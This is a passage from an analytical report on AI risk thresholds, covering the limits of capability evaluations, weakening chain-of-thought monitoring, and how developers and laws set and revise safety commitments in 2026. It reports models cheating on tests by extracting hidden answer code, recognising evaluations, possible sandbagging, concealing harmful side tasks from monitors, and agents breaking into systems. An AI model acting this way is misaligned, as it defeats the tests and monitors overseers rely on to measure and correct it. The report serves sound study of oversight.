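A developer can avoid the noise of human studies by giving tasks to the model itself. But good models eventually become too capable for the tasks to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

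The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Comparing the result with a hypothetical limit of 40 hours, or one working week, shows that it depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Side of a 40-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Below |
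| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Above |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Above |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The second interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

How cheating should be scored depends on the danger being tested for. A model that breaks into the testing system to find an answer hasn't shown that it can do the research the task required, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems. The attempt might therefore count as a failure under a threshold for automated research but as a success under one for cyberattacks. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two careful teams could get different results from the same model.

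This problem is worst for thresholds defined as a test score, as in Campos and colleagues' scheme. It would also affect a shared limit if regulators in two countries scored the tests differently. OpenAI's proposed alternative, perplexity, avoids the ceiling for now but is much less directly related to danger.

A threshold can still work with imprecise measurements when a model is far below it. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, even though its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. That uncertainty matters little if the whole range is safe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. METR concluded that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker if the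 competitors were themselves close to the threshold.

Testers can also write harder tasks, as OpenAI did for Astra. But each new test takes work, and the next model may soon reach the test's ceiling.

### Models that recognise tests

Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge "evaluation awareness". In January 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo said the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

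The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of the model and found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. A model can therefore get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often.

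Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a model without the tendency always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

Safety cases that rely on a model's good behaviour are therefore the hardest to defend. In its risk report for Opus 4.6 (reproduced in METR, 2026), Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR's review in March (METR, 2026) disagreed most about how sensitive that assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened it. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because recognising a test is much easier than consistently pursuing a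 hidden goal through months of tests and internal use, and Anthropic had evidence from both. But Apollo's tests could not settle the matter, so anyone who accepts Anthropic's conclusion has to rely on the other evidence.

Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signals associated with being tested and then repeated some of the tests. In simulated conversations, suppressing one of these signals moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. In separate tests of sabotage and blackmail, bad behaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests that the increase may have occurred because the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real, or because suspecting a test simply helps it recognise bad requests. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives safety cases evidence that doesn't depend on convincing the model that a test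 is real.

A model could also hide that it has crossed a capability threshold by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, reasoning that a model that learned to sandbag partway through would start to score worse. Scores fell markedly on eight of about 200 tasks. Anthropic found ordinary explanations for six, such as more frequent refusals, and thought harmless variation probably explained the other two. It still warned that subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions "could easily go undetected".

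### Models that are harder to monitor

If tests can't reveal everything, overseers can also watch what a model does in real use. Much of this monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the chain of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

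Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The company saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, and it thinks this may limit the risk to tasks that require less reasoning. Anthropic found a similar trend when it told models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, more than earlier models did in the same setting.

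In both companies' tests, people had told the model to avoid detection. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have been worse at catching Astra's misbehaviour. If the monitor were half as likely to detect it, the two models would have misbehaved at about the same rate.

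METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra's better results may still be accurate, but a fall in recorded misbehaviour is convincing only alongside separate evidence that the monitor still works.

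Losing monitorability weakens safety cases built on monitoring. It would weaken OpenAI's proposed limits for the whole industry even more, because the first of those limits is based on monitorability. OpenAI's answer is to keep written reasoning readable while developing ways to audit a model that don't depend on it. Some experts told Fortune that they feared a trend away from readable reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique.

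### Early warnings and safety margins

The usual remedy for an imperfect test is to act before the model reaches the dangerous level. A developer can set an early-warning level by estimating how far its models might advance before the next test and then while it builds new safeguards. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, that the dangerous level is 40 hours, and that a developer tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards. Its models could advance for six months after the last test that showed them below the early-warning level, and in that time their time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8. The early-warning level should therefore be about 14 hours.

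A safety margin allows for error in the test. If the test might underestimate the time horizon by a factor of three, the early-warning level falls to about 4.7 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, so the developer would have to start work on safeguards however METR scored the cheating. But on the assumed trend, models would reach 4.7 hours about a year before they reached 40 hours, and many models in that year would exceed the early-warning level without being dangerous.

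Early action is easier to justify when it is preparation. The METR post on the biology trial argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce how often they block legitimate scientific questions.

A developer can also act whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. With a twofold limit on uplift, the developer would add safeguards after the trial by Hong and colleagues, because the top of the interval was 2.62. This rule gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, whereas a rule that requires action only when a test proves danger lets it benefit from small and imprecise ones. But even a well-funded test can't rule out danger once models reach its maximum score.

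Testing during training gives developers more chances to notice a dangerous capability, and they can catch one before employees start using the model. Comparing versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, can also help, because an early version may reveal an ability that a later one hides. This works only if the ability appears before the model learns to hide it.

Outside evaluators can make results depend less on what the developer wants, but they need time and access. Apollo received the second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first and judged that proper experiments would have taken much longer. METR signed a confidentiality agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on private information. It also argued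 that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to establish that, closer to what OpenAI has since offered its embedded assessors.

### False alarms and missed dangers

With any imperfect test, a lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Dangerous models score 60 on average and safe ones 40, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

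| Threshold | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 45 |

The best threshold depends on what the developer must do when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to run further tests, 45 false alarms may be acceptable when almost nothing is missed. If it has to halt development, it will probably press for a higher threshold or start to ignore the alarms. It therefore makes sense to use a low threshold for responses that cause little disruption, and a higher one with stronger evidence for those that cause more.

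A more precise test reduces both kinds of error. If the standard deviation falls to 5 points, a threshold of 50 misses only 0.2 dangerous models and stops only 2 safe ones.

Sandbagging is different because it moves dangerous models' scores toward those of the safe group. If each dangerous model deliberately scores 20 points lower, both groups average 40 with the same spread, and no threshold can separate them. A threshold low enough to catch 98% of the dangerous models would also stop 98% of the safe ones. A safety margin can protect against ordinary measurement error, but developers need a different kind of test to protect against deliberate underperformance.

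### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could measure how often testers miss hidden capabilities by planting them in models. One team would train models to have a known ability or bad habit and conceal it, and another team would examine them alongside ordinary models without knowing which were which. By the 3/*n* rule, the testers would have to find the problem in all of 60 such models to show that they miss fewer than 5%. They would also have to report how many ordinary models they wrongly flagged. The experiment is limited because a model trained to hide something may hide it differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

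Developers could also publish predictions before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it could check whether the rate of misbehaviour in its simulation matches the rate in real use. If the rates matched for several models, that would be good evidence that the tests predict behaviour in real use, provided OpenAI regularly checked the monitor with planted cases of misbehaviour. For biology, repeated laboratory trials could show whether models with higher benchmark scores give novices more help.

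There would be strong evidence against relying on thresholds if competent teams repeatedly placed the same model on opposite sides of a line, even after agreeing on how to score it, or if a released model did something its developer had confidently ruled out. Thresholds could still be workable despite a few such errors if the safety margins were large enough to allow for them. They would be much harder to defend if the errors grew as models became more capable, because developers could then infer little about the next model from past results.

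## Who sets thresholds, and do developers keep to them?

Even a perfect test can only show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to set the threshold and make sure the developer acts when a model crosses it. For most models, the developer now does both. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

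### Claims to authority

Developers can argue that they should set thresholds because they know their systems best. They see test results first, know how long a safeguard takes to build, and can change a threshold in weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. Speed matters because thresholds become outdated quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, by August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting a framework that dated largely from 2023 as its models reached the levels described in it.

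But knowing a model well doesn't give a company the right to decide how much danger other people should face, and the company has an incentive to accept too much. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, and the company is worth $100 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it breaks even at a 2% chance of catastrophe. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would break even at 0.2%. Leaders who care about more than profit will be more cautious, but their competitors may not be.

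A company that judges itself can also leave its standard vague. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for the High level "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. A company can adapt a vague standard to a danger it didn't foresee, but an outsider can hardly ever show that the company has broken it.

Governments have a better claim than developers do to accept risk on the public's behalf, because voters can remove them. They also have intelligence about attackers, and they can compel a developer to stop. However, an elected government can choose a lenient limit or none at all, and its voters are only some of the people at risk. A pandemic started with a model's help would also kill people in countries that had no say in the model's release.

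A government could ask its citizens how much risk they would accept. The 272 experts in the MIT survey estimated how likely various catastrophes were, but their estimates don't show how much risk people would tolerate. Tolerance is hard to measure because people often give similar answers about a 1 in 10,000 risk and a 1 in a million risk, although the first is a hundred times larger. The wording also matters. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.3% over thirty years, and someone might accept the yearly figure but reject the thirty-year one. A regulator would get more useful answers from a randomly chosen group that had several days to hear evidence and question experts, though the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give people abroad.

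Courts can also hold developers to a standard. Under existing liability law, a company can owe compensation if it failed to take reasonable care, so nobody has to set a number in advance. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside any new law, and thezvi agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason, as the earlier example shows, is that a court can't collect $1 trillion from a company worth $100 billion, so liability does least to deter the largest possible harms.

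International bodies can claim authority because neither companies nor countries can easily hold back alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Signatories didn't have to agree on when to use those tools. One commented that the effort would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

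Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk wants competitors to review one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and a developer would have to show its rivals its product early.

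Companies may also break competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei's September plan therefore asked for waivers from antitrust rules, and The Indian Express reports that the idea had raised antitrust concerns inside the companies. Those rules are there for good reason, because companies can shield themselves from competition by agreeing to delay products. A government that sets or approves the limit removes much of the legal problem and can also check whether the limit serves the public.

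No higher authority can do this with rival states. Amodei thinks any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or cover so little that a breach would not threaten a country's military survival. An agreement of the second kind would leave out many of the capabilities that worry people most. An international body would therefore be most useful where countries can check compliance, which depends on the imperfect tests that developers already struggle with.

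These claims apply to different parts of setting a threshold. Developers are best placed to work out which test result corresponds to a given risk. Governments have the strongest claim to decide how much risk is too much, and an international agreement can keep that decision from putting one country at a disadvantage. Campos and colleagues separate the first two tasks in their framework by setting a risk tolerance first and then deriving the pass mark on a test from it. Most developers have chosen the pass mark without anyone having set the tolerance.

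### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to involving a public authority in the decision. It describes one way for developers of the largest models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way.

A developer that signs must define measurable tiers for four kinds of major risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also define tiers for other major risks unless tiers don't suit them, in which case it can use a different risk acceptance criterion. Tiers must be based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the level the model has reached. The developer must also justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable,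 and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

A signatory can continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. The Code gives no number for any tier, so the developer still proposes the level. But the European Commission can question that proposal, and under the Act it can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

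California's SB 53 defines the harm more exactly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Information already public in a similar form doesn't count, so the definition includes a comparison with existing alternatives.

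Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk. The state has therefore fixed how severe a harm has to be but not how likely. A developer could meet this part of the law by publishing a lenient threshold and keeping to it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

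New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The state would have set this limit, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and relies instead on published frameworks and incident reports.

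| Rule | Who sets the acceptable level | What a large developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer proposes it, and the Commission can object | Define tiers, justify them, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, within the state's definition of catastrophic harm | Publish thresholds and follow its own framework |
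| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing by law |

A law that makes developers follow their own documents also gives them a reason to promise less in the documents it covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real".

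A company may keep two documents for the innocent reason that it wants to try a demanding new threshold without risking a fine each time it needs to adjust it. OpenAI says its framework goes beyond legal requirements in places. If the law covered every ambitious promise, companies might make fewer of them. But with two documents, the thresholds that attract public attention may not be the ones a court would enforce.

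### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord added no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check these controls, an external auditor or evaluator would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the work.

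Under the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is different from assessing whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a company's monitor might detect every attempt by a model to break into another computer, while the company has decided to tolerate ten such attempts a month. An auditor could confirm that the monitor works perfectly, but nothing in the accord would prohibit the company from tolerating that many attempts.

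The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The companies did promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If those meetings produced shared thresholds, the accord's auditors and board committees could check whether companies kept to them. Without thresholds, the companies have mainly agreed to check that their controls work.

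Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further than either the accord or the American state laws. It would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The public authority would make the final decision, but someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

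thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide what is good enough. He doubts that legislators could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and he has similar doubts about whether mandatory tests would have any "teeth". A numerical limit would be harder to game than a requirement to write a report, but the developer would still supply much of the evidence about whether its model met the limit.

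### Promises that developers have changed

The most important recent change to a developer's own rules came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Now it would hold back for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

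Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. The earlier example of two developers supports this, since the developer that waited alone ended up worse off and barely lowered the chance of catastrophe.

Critics can reply that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep. If a developer promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead, the promise does not apply when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety. The developer also judges its own lead, and it can always find a reason to think a competitor is close behind.

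Amodei's own theory of how companies influence one another also counts against the change. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits say they joined because of it, and rival companies then become interested in adopting it. If this works, one company's promise to pause could delay others too, because they might copy it. There is some evidence that promises spread. On the day Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping training, and thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy also encourages its rivals to race toward more capable models.

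Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment has no threshold, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less reassuring result, but outsiders can't tell from it how much further the risk would have to rise before the company stopped.

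In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the provision to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

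The condition about overall risk depends mainly on whether attackers would switch between models. In the worked example, a model without safeguards adds 5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of the help its model would give, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. If every attacker uses the model with weaker safeguards, the added risk is 2.5 in 10,000, and OpenAI can relax its safeguards to just above the rival's level without increasing it. If half of the attackers use only OpenAI's model and the other half only the rival's, the same change raises the added risk from 1.5 in 10,000 to about 2.5, an increase equal to the entire limit of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example.

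OpenAI would make this judgement itself, although it would have to announce it. The clause is still more honest than an unconditional promise that the company didn't expect to keep, since readers know in advance when the requirements might change. OpenAI may drop the clause when it rewrites the framework. On 30 November, it argued for shared standards so that developers could progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". If all developers had to meet such standards, OpenAI would have much less need for the exception.

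### Why developers held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed their own work. This is evidence that developers sometimes accept delays for safety, but whether it is also evidence that thresholds work depends on what caused each delay.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security requirements, 7 August | It couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity | A threshold set in advance |
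| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run, August | Stronger capabilities and a wider tightening of standards | The threshold and the Hugging Face break-in together |
| Anthropic pauses some training of unreleased models for several weeks, August | Two incidents reported in late July | Incidents |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Safety and security work | Probably an incident |
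| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Fresh judgement of test results |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, November | "A higher standard of safety" | Fresh judgement |

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the best evidence for thresholds, because its framework had described the Critical level in advance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had taken the same precautionary approach to biology in 2025, so this was an established practice. In CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher also cited Astra as a case of a company pausing work over a risk threshold.

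The threshold less clearly explains the broader slowdown later that month. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but acknowledged that the break-in had shown its existing safety assumptions weren't strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to bring training runs up to the new requirements. A threshold should also stop work until requirements are met, but OpenAI was still writing some of these requirements.

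*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models in August after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The cause of OpenAI's pause in September is less clear. It came within days of the incident in which a model in training got past its network restrictions. OpenAI later said that the pause had "a real competitive cost" but didn't name a trigger, so the timing is the main reason to attribute it to the incident.

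OpenAI now cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. It shelved the model because of poor results on honesty and asking permission, which none of its published capability thresholds covered. The company may have had an internal limit for honesty, but it hadn't published one that outsiders could have used to predict the decision.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its latest AI model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no specific incident or security concern prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to Asianet Newsable.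 The number of issues fixed doesn't show how many serious ones remain. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but it hasn't published a measure of how much progress would be enough.

If a developer leads its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. However, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. It is therefore hard to know how much Anthropic sacrificed, or whether it would do the same if its share price fell.

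Only one of the six decisions clearly began with a threshold. Defenders of thresholds can call this an unfair test, because capability thresholds were never meant to catch a badly configured network or a decline in honesty. A developer should respond to those problems whether or not it has written a rule about them. Thresholds may also have effects that nobody sees, for instance if a company removes a dangerous ability during training so that it never has to report crossing one.

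The record is still worrying for anyone who hoped that thresholds would make developers act before something went wrong. If developers hold back only after an incident, they may be able to recover from a break-in, as Hugging Face could, but they would be too late to prevent the first AI-assisted pandemic. Developers using fresh judgement can act earlier, but whether they do depends on who is in charge and how much pressure they face at the time.

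None of these decisions tested a commitment very hard, either. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A much harder test would be if a company needed a year to build adequate safeguards while a competitor sold an equally capable model. No developer has publicly faced that choice and held its product back for the whole year, so the events of 2026 provide little evidence about whether a developer would keep to its threshold in that situation.

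### Telling revision from retreat

Developers should sometimes change their thresholds. A company that set a threshold in 2023 was guessing about models that didn't exist yet, and keeping a threshold that is too high or too low can do harm. A developer would have good reason to raise its threshold if laboratory trials showed that models scoring above it gave novices no real help with biology, and should lower it if people caused serious harm with models scoring below it.

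A revision is therefore justified when it rests on new evidence about the danger, the tests or the safeguards. A developer retreats when it loosens a rule because the rule has become inconvenient or because competitors don't follow it. By this standard, Anthropic's change in February was a retreat, since the company based it on what rivals would do rather than on new evidence that its models were safer. A retreat can be sensible, and Anthropic gave an argument for this one. But a company that presents a retreat as an improvement in measurement makes it harder for people to decide whether to trust its next promise.

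In their survey of open problems in risk management, Ziosi and colleagues similarly separate problems that persist because scientists disagree or lack the necessary methods from those that persist because organisations don't carry out what experts already agree on. A developer that changes a threshold because its test turned out to be unreliable has the first kind of problem and needs better science. More research won't fix the second kind, such as when a developer knows what safeguards it needs but doesn't build them in time.

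Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a company changed a threshold because of new evidence or for its own convenience, because the company usually gives a reason that sounds like evidence. The most useful record would show what the old rule would have required of the company's current models. If a developer raised a threshold from 50 to 60 on some test and had no model above 45, the change had no immediate benefit for the company. If its newest model scored 55, the change let it avoid safeguards it would otherwise have needed. The second revision might still be right, but it would deserve much closer scrutiny.

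The dates on which a developer loosens its rules could also help show whether the changes are connected to releases. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, evenly spaced. The 30-day periods before each release cover about a third of the year. If the developer loosened its rules six times on unrelated dates, the chance that all six changes fell within those periods would be only about 1 in 800. Such a pattern would suggest a connection, but it wouldn't prove bad faith. Developers learn the most about their tests while preparing a release, so honest revisions may also cluster then.

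The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. A company that only loosens its thresholds may be retreating, or it may have started with very cautious thresholds because it knew little, in which case better evidence should loosen them more often than it tightens them. It matters more whether the company ever accepts evidence that goes against its interests. Meta made one of its thresholds stricter when it replaced the rule that a model had to "uniquely enable" an attack, and OpenAI's rewrite may tighten some of its own.

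Existing law requires part of this record. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the European Code must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their frameworks. However, California allows the justification to come after the change, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later. If the release included the model's weights, nobody could undo it by then.

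Regulators could close this gap by requiring developers to give notice before a looser threshold takes effect. During the notice period, the developer would have to keep applying the old threshold, and outsiders could check the evidence for the new one. A tighter threshold could take effect at once. The notice period would somewhat delay replacing a threshold that was clearly wrong, but an emergency procedure could deal with cases where the old threshold was dangerous.

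Outside evaluators could supply information that companies leave out of their published explanations. Under Amodei's September plan, quoted by The Indian Express, embedded evaluators would assess models and "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". They could record when staff first knew a model's test score and when managers first discussed changing the rule. Thezvi notes that companies have limited evaluators' access partly to protect their intellectual property. However, a list of dates and decisions would reveal much less about how a model works than details of its training methods would.

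Employees can also expose a retreat that a company doesn't announce. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and his former colleague Jon Benton accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety, Business Standard reports. Their warnings are about the companies' overall direction and don't show that Anthropic broke a particular threshold. California's law protects certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers. That protection would be more useful if companies wrote their thresholds precisely enough for an employee to recognise a breach.
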